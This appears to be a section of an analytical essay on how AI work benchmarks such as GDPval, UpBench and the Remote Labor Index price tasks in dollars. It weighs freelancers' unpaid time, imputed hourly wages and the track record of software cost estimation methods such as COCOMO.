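Twenty-three minutes out of every 83 is about 28% of working time. Slides by the ILO's Uma Rani, on WageIndicator's website, give the same share, or about 8 hours a week, probably from the same surveys. Fairwork (2022), a project that rates working conditions on platforms, found an average of more than 8.5 unpaid hours a week in its own survey. The unpaid tasks it lists include searching for clients, applying for jobs, maintaining a profile, taking qualification tests and dealing with overly demanding clients.

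If a freelancer's prices cover all of this time, then 23/83 of a $600 payout, or about $166, pays for hours outside the paid work. This is only a rough guide to what a benchmark leaves out, because it includes unpaid time that isn't client work for any particular job, such as taking a test, and excludes any client work done during paid hours, such as a call about the second draft billed on an hourly contract.

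Freelancers also can't always get clients to pay for the extra time. According to Rani's slides, traditional self-employed workers build unpaid work into their prices, but competition makes this difficult on platforms. In the ILO survey, 60% of freelancers had lowered their bids to get work and 13% had done tasks for free to build their profiles. The payout may then be too small to cover the whole job at the freelancer's usual rate, but the agent still did less than the freelancer did for the same money.

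The 28% is also an average, and the share differs greatly between small and large jobs. If winning a client takes three hours whatever the size of the job, those hours are 38% of the total time for a job with five hours of production, but only 3% for one with 100 hours. Crediting an agent with the full payout is therefore probably most misleading for small jobs like those in UpBench.

Freelancers may spend money as well as time to win work. In the ILO survey, 69% of the freelancers on Upwork paid fees to submit or receive proposals. One American said she had sometimes spent $20 on bids within a week or two without getting a job.

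The risk of not being paid probably adds much less to the price. About a third of the workers in Fairwork's survey had completed a task and received nothing for it, and 34% of the freelancers in the ILO survey had had work rejected by clients. But these figures count workers who had this happen at least once, so they don't show what share of jobs goes unpaid. The average Remote Labor Index freelancer had done 89 jobs. If one of those went unpaid, charging about 1% more for the rest would make up for it.

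### Evidence from crowd work

Survey respondents have to estimate their unpaid time and may get it wrong. In *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021) measured it with a browser plugin that 100 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers installed for a week. The workers completed 40,903 tasks in that time. The plugin recorded which of the site's pages each worker had open and whether they were typing, scrolling or moving the mouse. It counted time on task pages as paid, unless the task expired before the worker finished. It counted time spent searching for tasks, messaging employers or checking earnings as unpaid.

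Toxtli and colleagues found that the typical worker spent 33% of their time on unpaid activities, and that including this time reduced the median wage from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour. The true share may be higher, because they left breaks and time spent reading instructions out of both the paid and unpaid totals.

The 33% for Mechanical Turk workers is close to the 28% for freelancers, but this may be a coincidence. Because tasks on Mechanical Turk are short, workers are constantly looking for the next one. A freelancer may spend hours on a proposal and then have work for two weeks. Freelancers also discuss the brief and revise drafts, which rarely happens with one-minute tasks.

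Experience also seems to matter. Workers who had completed tasks reserved for "masters", a status on the site, spent about 20% of their time on unpaid activities, compared with 43% for the others. The size of this gap is uncertain because only 21 workers had completed such tasks. If skilled freelancing works the same way, established freelancers with regular clients will spend a much smaller share of their time on unpaid activities than the average freelancer.

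The study is more useful as a check on surveys. Its workers spent about 30 unpaid minutes per paid hour, while workers on similar platforms told the ILO they spent 20. The two groups differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that people may underestimate their unpaid time, and freelancers could do the same.

### What happens when the brief says less

A manager who tells an analyst which spreadsheet has the right sales figures and how to lay out the report has already done some of the analyst's work. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much GPT-5 depended on such help by removing details from GDPval's prompts, such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. The new prompts were on average 42% as long as the originals.

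Human experts graded GPT-5's work and found that it did worse with the short prompts than with the full ones. It struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The people who wrote the full prompts had therefore done part of the job, so an agent credited with the full dollar value of such a task is also credited with their work.

Only GPT-5 worked from the short prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that it handles vague requests worse than people do. Professionals might have done worse with them too. A professional would normally ask a colleague where the sales figures were, which GPT-5 couldn't do. GPT-5 is an old model by now, and newer ones may cope better.

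Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark makes the agent find the relevant information itself. According to Brand and Burnham, its tasks in banking, consulting and law come with many irrelevant files. In February 2026 the best score on APEX-Agents was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval, even though its tasks took experts about 2 hours and GDPval's took about 7. The irrelevant files may explain some of this difference, but Mercor also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, and the two benchmarks grade work differently.

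In SWE-Lancer, the agent sometimes had less information than the freelancer because it didn't get the comments and screenshots on the issues. According to naterush, the agent could run the app with its changes but got only a text log and couldn't see the screen. If a bug put a button in the wrong place, a freelancer could compare the client's screenshot with the repaired page, while an agent had to infer the layout from text.

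naterush found design help in the comments but looked at only three issues, which is too few to show how common it was. Giving the agent every comment would also create a new problem, because applicants post their proposed fixes in the same thread, which may therefore include the winning solution. A fair version would include what the company had explained before it hired anyone, but leave out the applicants' proposals. The agent would then have the information that the freelancer started with, and would still have to do the diagnosis.

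### Agents with expert feedback

UpBench comes closest to including revisions. For the second attempt, an agent received its failed work and an expert's comments on each rubric item. Yi and colleagues report the second-attempt results for each model.

| Model | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Retried jobs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23% |
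| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19% |

Upwork advertises this as an increase of up to 70%. That is correct for GPT-5, which rose from 19.6% to 33.5%, but it amounts to only 14 more jobs out of every 100. The final rates are too low for all three models because some failed jobs never got a second attempt. If those jobs had passed at the same rate as the ones that were retried, the final rates would have been one to three percentage points higher.

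It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the feedback because, as Yi and colleagues acknowledge, they didn't let the agents retry the same jobs without it. An agent can fail once because of an unlucky choice and succeed the next time without help. If 10% of GPT-5's failures would have passed on a plain retry, the feedback would account for only about 9 of the 19 percentage points in the last column.

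The gains also varied by model and field. Gemini and GPT-5 each gained about 20 completed jobs in engineering and architecture. Claude gained only about 4 there, partly because it had already completed 56% of those jobs alone. Its completion rate rose most in data science, from 64% to 93%, but that field had only 14 jobs, so the increase was from 9 to 13.

Feedback couldn't fix some failures. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, a critique of the study, describes a job to find marketing contacts at American app companies, which the agent failed both alone and with an expert's help. The agent had no web access, so it couldn't look up who currently worked at these companies, as a freelancer with a browser could.

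The feedback also differs from what a client would give. All the experts had a 100% job success score on Upwork, and they told the agent which rubric items it had failed, then graded the new version against the same items. A client may know less about the craft and say only that a page feels cluttered. But the client knows things that no rubric contains, and can accept a good solution that the rubric's author didn't think of. The second attempt mostly tests whether an agent can correct errors an expert has pointed out, and is a weak test of whether it can discover what somebody wants.

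These results date from 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. Newer agents would probably complete more of UpBench's jobs alone, so there would be fewer failed jobs for feedback to fix.

### Which way the score is wrong

Some client work disappears when an agent does the job. If a company already has an agent, nobody has to spend unpaid time writing proposals, and the company doesn't have to read them. The company might then save the whole payout even though the agent did only part of what the freelancer did. Someone still has to work out what to make. If an employee spends two hours turning a vague idea into a complete brief, the agent shouldn't get credit for that time.

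Agents may also need less discussion than freelancers. An agent can generate a deliverable for only a few dollars, so a client who can't describe the logo they want could ask for ten versions and pick one. The client still has to look at all ten, and this approach works better for a logo than for a tax calculation.

A dollar score overstates the work the agent did on each completed job, because the price includes client work that the task files leave out. The score can also understate how many jobs the agent could complete, because the agent had no one to ask and sometimes lacked information that the freelancer had.

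Suppose 100 jobs paid $600 each, and $430 of each payout was for making the deliverable. An agent that completes 20 of them gets credit for $12,000, but its own work accounts for only $8,600. If being able to ask questions raised that to 28 jobs, its work would account for $12,040, and the original score would happen to be about right. If questions helped with only one more job, the correct figure would be $9,030, and the original score would be a third too high. If they doubled the number of completed jobs to 40, the correct figure would be $17,200, and the original score would be much too low.

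Which of these is closest depends on why agents fail. When the Remote Labor Index came out, many deliverables were incomplete or had corrupted files, and no answer from a client would have fixed that. For those agents, the full payout was probably too high. As agents get better at producing the files, misunderstandings are likely to cause a larger share of the remaining failures, and the lack of a client to ask will lower their scores more.

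## Pricing tasks by expert hours and occupational wages

The fifth premise is that an imputed price, the estimated hours multiplied by the occupation's hourly wage, can substitute for a missing payout, so that a task with an imputed price of $400 would have sold for about $400. GDPval is the best-known benchmark that uses this formula, and its prices depend on which occupations it covers, experts' estimates of how long each task takes, and government wage figures for those occupations.

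### How GDPval chose its occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues started from US GDP instead of a marketplace. They chose the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of GDP in the second quarter of 2024, from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%). Together these sectors make up about 76% of GDP.

They then assigned every occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation, and looked in each sector for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation qualified as digital if at least 60% of its duties in O*NET were digital, with more weight on duties that O*NET rates as frequent, important or relevant. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classified the duties as digital or not. The final list has 44 occupations rather than 45 because retail trade has only four. Workers in the 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

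A sector's share of GDP is a poor guide to how much people earn by working in it. Real estate has the largest share, but its five occupations earn about $62 billion a year, compared with $741 billion for the five in professional services, which include software developers and lawyers. The full benchmark has 30 tasks for each occupation, so concierges, who earn $1.8 billion a year in total, have as many tasks as general and operations managers, who earn $477 billion.

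*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduces a rival benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Kan and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to build a general-purpose benchmark on GDP shares or O*NET occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can get a high return from the most capable models. Their benchmark therefore covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. This selection suits their goal of tracking the most capable models. Although GDPval's wider list includes concierges, it is more useful for measuring how much ordinary office work AI can do.

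### From a task to a dollar value

The people who wrote GDPval's tasks had at least 4 years of experience in their occupation and 14 on average. Fewer than 10% of applicants got to contribute. Each expert based tasks on their past work and supplied a request, any files it needed and a finished deliverable. Every task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. One reviewer from the same occupation had to confirm that someone in that occupation could do the task with the files provided.

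The experts reported how long each task takes in real life, and several reviewers from the occupation checked the figure and corrected errors. No one timed the tasks, and Patwardhan and colleagues accept that some figures may be too high or too low. The wages are national medians for May 2024 from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The most expensive task shows how the formula works. Its price is $32,028.70, and the longest task in the benchmark takes 605 hours. Dividing one by the other gives exactly $52.94 an hour, so the two figures almost certainly belong to the same task:

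605 hours × $52.94 = $32,028.70

That is about 15 weeks of full-time work. If the reviewers had judged 400 hours more realistic, the price of the same deliverable would have dropped to $21,176.

| | Full set (1,320 tasks) | Public set (220 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours | 4 | 5 |
| Mean hours | 8.63 | 9.49 |
| Longest task | 605 hours | 100 hours |
| Cheapest task | $8.53 | $12.59 |
| Median price | $147 | $175 |
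| Mean price | $391 | $398 |
| Most expensive task | $32,029 | $4,114 |

Most tasks are much smaller than the averages. Half of the tasks in the full set cost less than $147, and a quarter cost less than $71. The 605-hour task accounts for about 6% of the full set's total value of roughly $517,000, as much as 217 tasks at the median price. It isn't in the public set, where the most expensive task costs about an eighth as much.

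### Two averages for the same tasks

For the 220 public tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues report averages of 9.49 hours and $398 in their summary table, but 404 minutes (6.73 hours) and $361 in their cost analysis.

They don't explain the gap, but they describe the two calculations differently. For the dollar values, they averaged experts' time estimates. For the cost analysis, they used the time that the task's writer reported, after reviewers had validated it. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long healthcare and finance tasks, also describes the 404 minutes as the mean validated self-reported time. Reviewers may have expected the tasks to take about 40% longer, on average, than the writers did.

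That can't be the whole explanation, because moving from the higher average to the lower one removes 2.76 hours per task but only $37, which is less than $14 per hour. All 44 occupations have a higher median wage than that. If the cost analysis used the same wages, it must have longer times for some tasks in well-paid occupations and much shorter times for tasks in badly paid ones.

The discrepancy changes the average price by only about 10%. It matters more when comparing GDPval with a benchmark that measures task size in hours, since the average task is either a long or a short working day. The average value of an hour also changes, from $42 to $54.

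### Scores since launch

GDPval's main score does not use the dollar values of its tasks. Experts from the relevant occupation compare the model's deliverable with the human one, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie. At launch, each model made three attempts at every public task, and three experts graded each attempt.

The best model at launch in autumn 2025 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham.

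Because ties count toward the score, a model that equals the experts scores above 50%. If 14% of comparisons are ties, two equally good competitors would each win 43% and score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74%. It won 60% of the comparisons and lost 26%, so the graders preferred its work more than twice as often as they preferred the expert's. Individual verdicts are less certain, since two human graders agreed only about 71% of the time on average.

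The 74% is probably too low for today's models. OpenAI still uses GDPval. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026), by OpenAI economists Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, compares the benchmark with business use of the company's models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), the comparison covers 19 kinds of business department. The share of requests that went to OpenAI's most capable models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6, released in July, had improved more on GDPval.

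The correlation was 0.34, which corresponds to about 12% of the variation between departments. With only 19 departments, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69. The check is useful because it compares GDPval with something businesses do, but the result is weak. The check is also based on how much people used the models, so it can't show whether a $400 task is worth $400 to anyone.

Outside testers also use the GDPval tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Its version of the test ranks models against each other and includes no human deliverables, so its results can't update the 74% figure.

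### Where newer benchmarks get their hours and prices

Several benchmarks from 2026 also measure professional work in hours, dollars or both. *$OneMillion-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 400 tasks in law, finance, industry, healthcare and natural science, with values based on senior professionals' time. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) has 108 tasks for an agent to carry out on a computer desktop, such as filing an expense claim across several websites. The table compares them with the other benchmarks that report how long people need to complete the tasks.

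| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the hours | Source of the dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 | Experts' reports, checked by reviewers | US median wages |
| $OneMillion-Bench | 400 | Senior professionals' time | Market wages |
| *Joules-to-GDP* | GDPval's 220 public tasks | Recorded times of experts with and without AI | US median wages |
| OfficeVal | 100 | Timed office workers | A separate price label |
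| APEX-Agents | 480 | Experts who completed a sample of the tasks | None |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | Human operating times | Wage totals for the whole set only |
| DAYJOB | 130 | Task writers' estimates | None |

Tasks with the same dollar value can take very different numbers of hours. If the tasks in $OneMillion-Bench are worth $1 million in total, as its name suggests, they average about $2,500 each, more than six times the GDPval average. That could reflect long tasks or high wages, since 50 hours at $50 and 25 hours at $100 both come to $2,500.

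*Joules-to-GDP* compares a task's imputed price with and without AI assistance. For each GDPval task, one expert produces a reference deliverable alone and a different expert produces one using Claude. The recorded time covers reading the request, doing the work and checking it, plus any time the assisted expert spends waiting for the AI.

The assisted experts needed about 23% less time on average, so a task priced at $400 from the unassisted time would be priced at about $308 from the assisted time. But the assisted work was apparently better, because GLM 5.2, the strongest AI model tested, matched or beat it only about half as often as it did the unassisted work. Some of the difference may come from the people, since nobody did the same task both ways, but the formula would give better work a lower price whenever a tool improves both speed and quality.

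The choice of reference also changes how much value an AI system appears to produce. GLM 5.2 produced about $72 of value per task, after running costs, when measured against experts working alone. The same outputs were worth about 70% less, or roughly $22 per task, when measured against the assisted experts. As more professionals use AI, evaluators will have to decide which working time to treat as normal.

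In OfficeVal, the hours and the prices come from separate sources. Practitioners proposed 1,715 office tasks of the kind they might give to an assistant or intern. Experts kept 595 that had a clear purpose and deliverable. Of these, 282 remained after at least two of three senior experts judged them long enough and still feasible. Zhou and colleagues chose the final 100 from this group and rebuilt the files to remove private information. They then paid people to do the tasks without AI language models and recorded the time, which averaged 2.32 hours.

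Timing people avoids having to estimate how long they worked, but it doesn't guarantee that they finished the job well. On some OfficeVal tasks, even the best human attempt scored zero, so the recorded time is the length of a failed attempt. GDPval's hours are less precise, but they are for work that reviewers had accepted.

APEX-Agents, OSWorld 2.0 and DAYJOB give hours for each task but no price. Multiplying the hours by a wage gives an imputed price, but its accuracy is limited by that of the hours. For DAYJOB's healthcare tasks, the writers chose from eight time ranges, and the median task fell between 5 and 10 hours. At $50 an hour, that task's imputed price is between $250 and $500.

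*OSWORLD 2.0* instead uses wages to estimate which parts of the economy its tasks resemble. It matches the tasks to families of occupations and adds up what people in those occupations earn. Document preparation accounts for 23.8% of the total, and software and databases for 17.8%. These shares describe the benchmark's coverage and don't put a price on individual tasks, such as an expense claim.

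A price per task would still be useful for OSWorld 2.0, because it could be compared directly with the cost of running an AI system. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, which is about $72 of labor at GDPval's average rate of $45 an hour. Claude Opus 4.8, the best system at launch, also cost about $72 per task, and it fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

The comparison is already out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores probably include partial credit, so they shouldn't be compared with the 20.6%. Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% with partial credit.

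### What the wage adds to the hours

A task's imputed price is its expert hours multiplied by the occupation's wage. The wage is the same for every task within an occupation, so ranking those tasks by price gives the same order as ranking them by hours. The two orders can differ only between occupations. For example, a manager's four-hour task at $60 an hour is priced at $240, while a clerk's ten-hour task at $20 an hour is priced at $200.

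In GDPval, most of the variation in price comes from the hours. The middle half of the tasks runs from 2 to 8 hours, a fourfold range, and from $71 to $354, a fivefold range. If long tasks are about equally common in well-paid and badly paid occupations, and hours and prices both roughly follow log-normal curves, the correlation between them on log scales is

ln(4) / ln(5) ≈ 0.86

This is fairly close to the 0.785 between hours and payouts in the Remote Labor Index, but the scatter there comes from hundreds of separate deals between clients and freelancers, while in GDPval it comes only from which of 44 occupational wages the researchers looked up for each task.

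*Joules-to-GDP* reports the share of tasks on which GLM 5.2 matched or beat an unassisted expert. The results don't show AI doing worse at the work of highly paid people, a pattern that could still have made the wage useful as a measure of difficulty.

| Type of work | Matched or beat the expert | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Concierge and recreation work | 96% | 87–100% |
| Software development | 80% | 40–100% |
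| Management | 79% | 62–92% |
| Legal | 60% | 20–100% |
| Office and administrative support | 38% | 16–62% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 28% | 8–63% |

Managers and nurse practitioners both earn far more than concierges or office clerks, but the model did well at management and badly at healthcare. Among the lower-paid jobs, it did very well at concierge work and badly at office support. Each occupation has only five tasks, so the intervals are wide, and the judge was an AI model that agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. These results could miss a moderate effect of wages, but a strong one seems unlikely.

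The time a task takes people is probably a better guide than its imputed price to how hard it is for AI, because the wage mostly adds noise. When GDPval came out, models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed 20–24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes and none that take more than 163 minutes.

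Neither number reflects how the task is set up. A GDPval request averages 337 words, while a DAYJOB healthcare request averages 49 and comes with about 20 files, many of them irrelevant. DAYJOB also grades more strictly, since one missed requirement fails the whole attempt. Finley and colleagues found that the strongest of 30 model configurations, Claude Opus 5.5, passed only 24.7% of its attempts at the healthcare tasks. But a task that takes a nurse ten hours would have the same imputed price in either benchmark, no matter how much of the problem was already solved in the request.

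### What a payout has that an imputed price lacks

No buyer has agreed to pay an imputed price. If one analyst spends four hours on a market report and another spends nine hours on an equally good one, the formula prices the second report at more than twice the first, but a client who could choose between them wouldn't pay double. Competition puts some limit on what a slow freelancer can charge, while in GDPval only the reviewers can reject an inflated number of hours.

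Prices set this way also lack some evidence of value because nobody bought the work. A payout shows that one client wanted that particular piece of work, whereas the formula gives two ten-hour analyses the same price even if one is used to decide a merger and the other is never read.

Imputed prices don't depend on a freelancer's country, reputation or luck in bidding. Two tasks with the same hours in the same occupation always get the same price, and an evaluator can update every price when new wage data come out. An evaluator can also price work that companies never sell, such as a nurse's care plan or a manager's staff schedule.

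The Remote Labor Index allows a rough test of the fifth premise, which is about how closely the two kinds of price agree, because it has both hours and payouts. Its projects took 28.9 hours on average. At GDPval's average of $45 an hour, that gives an imputed price of about $1,300, roughly twice the average payout of $633. The imputed price is most likely too high because US wages for employees are the wrong rate for freelancers who compete worldwide.

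OfficeVal's prices are even further from GDPval's. Its average task takes 2.32 hours and has a price label of $6.86, while GDPval's rate would put it at about $105, roughly fifteen times as much. Zhou and colleagues recorded the prices in Chinese yuan, and the average label works out at about 20 yuan, or $3, per hour of work. Experts estimated most of these labels, so they are weaker evidence than payouts.

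For expensive professional services, the imputed price can instead be too low. American lawyers earn about $88 an hour on average, judging by their total wages and employment, so two hours of a lawyer's work has an imputed price of around $175. That is well below the $600 or more that Brand and Burnham think a corporate lawyer could cost. The client's bill also covers the firm's offices, support staff and profit.

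A more suitable hourly rate would fix much of the error in the averages. At $22 an hour, the formula matches the Remote Labor Index's average by construction. It would still misprice many individual projects, and any single wage would put the earbuds animations and the apartment designs in the wrong order by price.

So the premise is reasonable for the average of many tasks, provided that the wage comes from the market where the work would be sold, but it is much weaker for a single task. *Joules-to-GDP* suggests checking the formula against independent expert valuations, and GDPval's public tasks would suit such a test. Researchers could show the deliverables to managers who buy that kind of work and ask what they would pay, without revealing the hours. If the answers closely followed the imputed prices within each occupation, the hours would be a good substitute for a buyer's valuation.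 If managers offered about the same for a four-hour report and a nine-hour one, the formula would mostly measure how long people took.

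## What software cost estimation shows about pricing by effort

The hours used to impute a price are usually someone's estimate, as in GDPval. Software companies have based prices on estimated hours for about half a century, and they find out how long each finished project took. Their experience gives some idea of how wrong such estimates tend to be and how far a price can depart from the effort involved.

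### From features to a price

An estimator needs some measure of a program's size to price it before it is written. Allan Albrecht of IBM introduced one such measure, function points, in 1979, according to IEEE's *Functional Point Analysis*. Function points measure what a program does for its users, regardless of programming language. The estimator counts the program's inputs, outputs, inquiries (requests that get an immediate answer), internal files and files shared with other systems, then weights each item by its complexity and adds up the weights to get the program's size.

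The best-known way to turn size into effort is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives the formula for its successor:

effort in person-months = 2.94 × size^E × cost drivers

Size is in thousands of lines of code. The exponent E depends on five ratings, such as how well the team works together and how familiar this kind of project is. The cost drivers are multipliers for other things that speed up or slow down the work, and for an average project they all equal 1. Multiplying the effort by the average labor cost per month gives the cost of the project. An imputed price uses the same formula, with hours instead of months.

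Take an invented app for tracking expenses, in which every item is of average complexity.

| Item | Count | Weight | Function points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Outputs | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Inquiries | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Internal files | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Shared files | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| Total | | | 154 |

The manual allows 53 lines of Java per function point, so the app needs about 8,160 lines. With the middle ratings listed in *COCOMO Quick Reference*, a course page, E is about 1.10, and the effort is

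2.94 × 8.16^1.10 ≈ 29.6 person-months

At $10,000 per person-month, the app would cost about $296,000. By the same calculation, building the same features in C, an older language that takes 128 lines per function point, would take 78 person-months and cost $780,000.

The exponent matters more as projects grow. For a program of 100,000 lines, the manual's exponent (E) of 1.15 gives an estimate of 587 person-months, while an exponent of 1.10 would give 466. The right exponent is uncertain. *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) reports that practitioners typically believe effort grows faster than size, while most empirical studies suggest it grows more slowly. The studies' results also seem to depend on how the researchers analyzed the data.

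The Center for Software Engineering calibrated COCOMO II on 161 projects and recommends that companies recalibrate it on their own projects. Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024) criticizes the original COCOMO for overfitting a tiny dataset and points out that developers write different numbers of lines of code to do the same thing.

### A billion dollars' worth of Linux

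Long before AI benchmarks had dollar totals, Wheeler (2001), in *More Than a Gigabuck*, put one on free software. Wheeler wrote a program called SLOCCount to count lines of code and ran it on Red Hat Linux 7.1, a package of the Linux operating system and its applications. It found 30.15 million lines. Wheeler then applied a simple version of the original COCOMO to each component:

person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

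The components added up to 7,956 person-years. Wheeler multiplied this by an average US programmer's salary of $56,286, and by 2.4 for offices, equipment and other overhead, to get $1.07 billion.

The total depends on how the software is divided into components. If Wheeler had treated all 30.15 million lines as one program, the estimate would have been about $1.36 billion, because the formula's estimated cost rises faster than program size. Treating the components separately was sensible, since different groups had mostly developed them independently.

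The $1.07 billion is an estimate of the cost of writing the same code again in the United States by conventional commercial methods, excluding planning, translation into other languages and font design. It is not what anyone had paid for the code or what the package was worth to users. Red Hat included two word processors, two spreadsheets and two databases, and the total counts them all, though many users would have needed only one of each. A clever programmer can sometimes provide more functions with less code, as Wheeler acknowledges, and the formula would give that program a lower price.

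The version released about a year earlier had an estimated cost of $600 million. The increase since then does not measure a year's work, because much of it came from adding programs that had been in development for years. The Mozilla web browser and its companion programs alone added 2 million lines of code.

In 2008 the Linux Foundation updated the calculation for another version of Linux, Fedora 9, and got $10.8 billion. The study's title describes this as a development cost, but the foundation's announcement called it an estimate of "the value of Linux". Linux may well be worth more than that to its users, but counting lines of code can't show whether it is. A benchmark that adds up hours times wages also produces an estimate of cost, which is just as easy to present as an estimate of value.

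### How far off estimates are

Wheeler's estimate was never tested, because nobody rewrote Linux from scratch. Moløkken and Jørgensen's *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* compared ten surveys of ordinary projects and concluded that 60–80% of projects ran over budget or schedule. The average overrun in cost or effort was probably 30–40%, so a job estimated at 100 hours would take 130 to 140 on average.

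The consultancy Standish Group reported a much higher average cost overrun of 89%. Moløkken and Jørgensen doubted this figure, partly because the questionnaire seemed to have no option for projects that finished early, which would have been recorded as overruns of less than 20%. The consultancy also refused to explain how it had chosen its sample. None of the other surveys used a random sample, and many relied on managers' reports about their own projects. In a 2014 review, Jørgensen nevertheless put the average overrun at about 30% and found little change since the 1980s.

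Formulas don't seem to estimate effort better than people do. In one Dutch survey, projects estimated with function points had larger overruns than other projects, although companies may have used the method on harder projects. Jørgensen concludes that estimation models are on average somewhat less accurate than experts. GDPval's reliance on expert judgment is therefore reasonable, and replacing it with a formula based on something such as the length of the deliverable would probably make its hour estimates less accurate.

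Estimators can disagree widely about the same job, which an average overrun doesn't show. Aranda (2005), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation*, gave 23 people a ten-page description of a program for analyzing foreign trade statistics and three pages about the client and the development team. They worked alone, using any method they liked, and their estimates of how long the project would take ranged from 3 to 28 months.

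Part of this spread was deliberate. Aranda divided the participants into three groups, whose documents differed only in a quote from a manager at the client. In one version, the manager admitted having no experience with software projects but guessed that this one would take 2 months. In another, the guess was 20 months, and in the third, the manager made no guess.

| Manager's guess | Participants | Average estimate | Longest estimate ÷ shortest |
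|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 9 | 6.8 months | 4.3 |
| None | 6 | 8.3 months | 3.75 |
| 20 months | 8 | 17.4 months | 2.8 |

Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in a different sense from the price and time anchors of an evaluation. People start from a number they have seen and don't move far enough from it. The guess of 20 months roughly doubled the estimates, and it had about the same effect on participants who had estimated real projects before. The difference between the 2-month group and the group without a guess was not statistically significant.

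The experiment was small, and most participants were graduate students. Nobody built the program, so there is no correct answer to compare the estimates with. But other researchers have found the same weakness in professionals. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) cites experiments in which irrelevant numbers influenced people's estimates even after researchers told them to ignore the numbers. Jørgensen found no reliable way to undo the effect and advises keeping such numbers away from estimators.

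If GDPval's reviewers saw the task writer's estimate of the hours before making their own, their agreement is weaker evidence for that estimate than it seems. In planning poker, software developers avoid this problem by revealing their estimates simultaneously, and benchmark reviewers could easily do the same. Jørgensen also reports that an average of independent estimates tends to be more accurate than most of the individual ones.

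### From an estimate to a winning bid

A quoted price may not match the programmer's estimate of effort, even when that estimate is accurate. A programmer who expects a job to take 100 hours, and normally charges $40 an hour, might quote $2,500 instead of $4,000 because the client seems unwilling to pay more. This practice, called pricing to win, can be a sensible way to get a first review or a long-term client, but anyone who divides the $2,500 by $40 will conclude that the job takes about 62 hours.

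The client's wishes can also affect the estimate itself. Jørgensen argues in *How to Get a Low Price on Your Next Software Development Project* that providers become overoptimistic when clients mention unrealistically low prices or suggest that attractive work may follow. In two of the surveys that Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed, 8% and 16% of respondents listed pricing to win among their estimation methods. The true shares are probably higher, since managers may not notice the pressure or may not want to admit it.

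A low price can win for another reason, even if every bidder quotes honestly. Some bidders will overestimate the work and others will underestimate it, and a client who picks a low bid is likely to get someone who underestimated. This is the winner's curse. Jørgensen, in *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, gives a formula for its size when the bidders' estimates are right on average:

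expected overrun = (1 − r × s) × (1 − w)

Here w is the winner's estimate divided by the average estimate, r is the correlation between estimated and actual effort, and s is the standard deviation of actual effort divided by that of the estimates. In Jørgensen's example, r is 0.6, s is 0.5 and the client picks a bidder whose estimate is half the average, so the expected overrun is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%.

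In hours, this means the bidders expect the job to take 100 hours on average, the winner expects 50, and the winner will probably need about 85. Of the 50-hour gap between the two estimates, 15 hours come from the winner being faster than average and 35 from optimism. The overrun is 35% of the average estimate and 70% of the winner's. If the winner charges a fixed price based on $40 an hour, the payout is $2,000 for work that would cost $3,400 at that rate. The client doesn't necessarily gain the difference, because a provider who is losing money may cut corners.

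This can happen without competitive bidding. Jørgensen points out in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects* that it can affect any choice between projects that depends on their estimated cost. It may explain much of the usual overrun, since Jørgensen's 2014 review found no tendency to underestimate in settings with less price competition, such as in-house development.

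The payouts in AI benchmarks are probably less affected by the winner's curse than this example is. Clients on Upwork's predecessor rarely picked one of the cheapest applicants, and Expensify sets its own prices. A contributor may still accept an Expensify job because they underestimated the work, but that doesn't lower the payout.

### Failures among 785,325 small projects

Jørgensen's *Failure Factors of Software Projects at a Global Outsourcing Marketplace* examines what happens after a client accepts a bid. The data cover 785,325 projects from May 2001 to October 2012 on vWorker, a marketplace that later merged with Freelancer.com. Nearly all had fixed prices, which ranged from $1 to $30,000. The mean was $146 and the median $50, so most were even smaller than the jobs in the Remote Labor Index.

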